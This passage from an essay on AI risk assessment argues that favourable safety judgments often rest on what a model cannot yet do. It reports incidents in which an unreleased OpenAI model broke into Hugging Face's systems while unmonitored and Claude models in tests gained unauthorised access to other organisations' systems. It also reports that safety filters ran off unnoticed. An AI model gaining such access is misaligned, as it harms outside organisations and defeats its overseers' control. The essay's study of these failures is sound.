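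The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their verdict concerns models that can use tools, so it doesn't measure the danger of a text-only chat system. But it shows that a favourable judgment of a model much stronger than GPT-2 can still rest mainly on what the model cannot do.

Anthropic recognises how fragile this is. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

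OpenAI got a judgment of this kind wrong. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

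A judgment based on the output channel doesn't weaken in the same way. However good a model becomes at writing payment instructions, no money moves unless a program carries them out. But the judgment holds only while the channel stays closed, and people can be wrong about whether it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

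Text filters can also be off without anyone realising it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in filtering from May 2025 to April 2026. A developer who relies on a filter therefore has to check both that it works and that it is running.

For a plain chat window, checking where the model's output goes can take fairly little work. The developer lists every program that receives the output, and repeats the check whenever someone adds a feature. This check gives no assurance about flattery, bad medical advice or help with weapons, because those harms require only that a person read the output, which is what a chat window is for. To guard against them, the developer has to keep testing the model itself.

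OpenAI says that when it approves a model, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for approval might no longer hold. A developer of a text-only system could do the same. Its list might include a new payment tool, a decision to publish the weights, or a particular score on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories.
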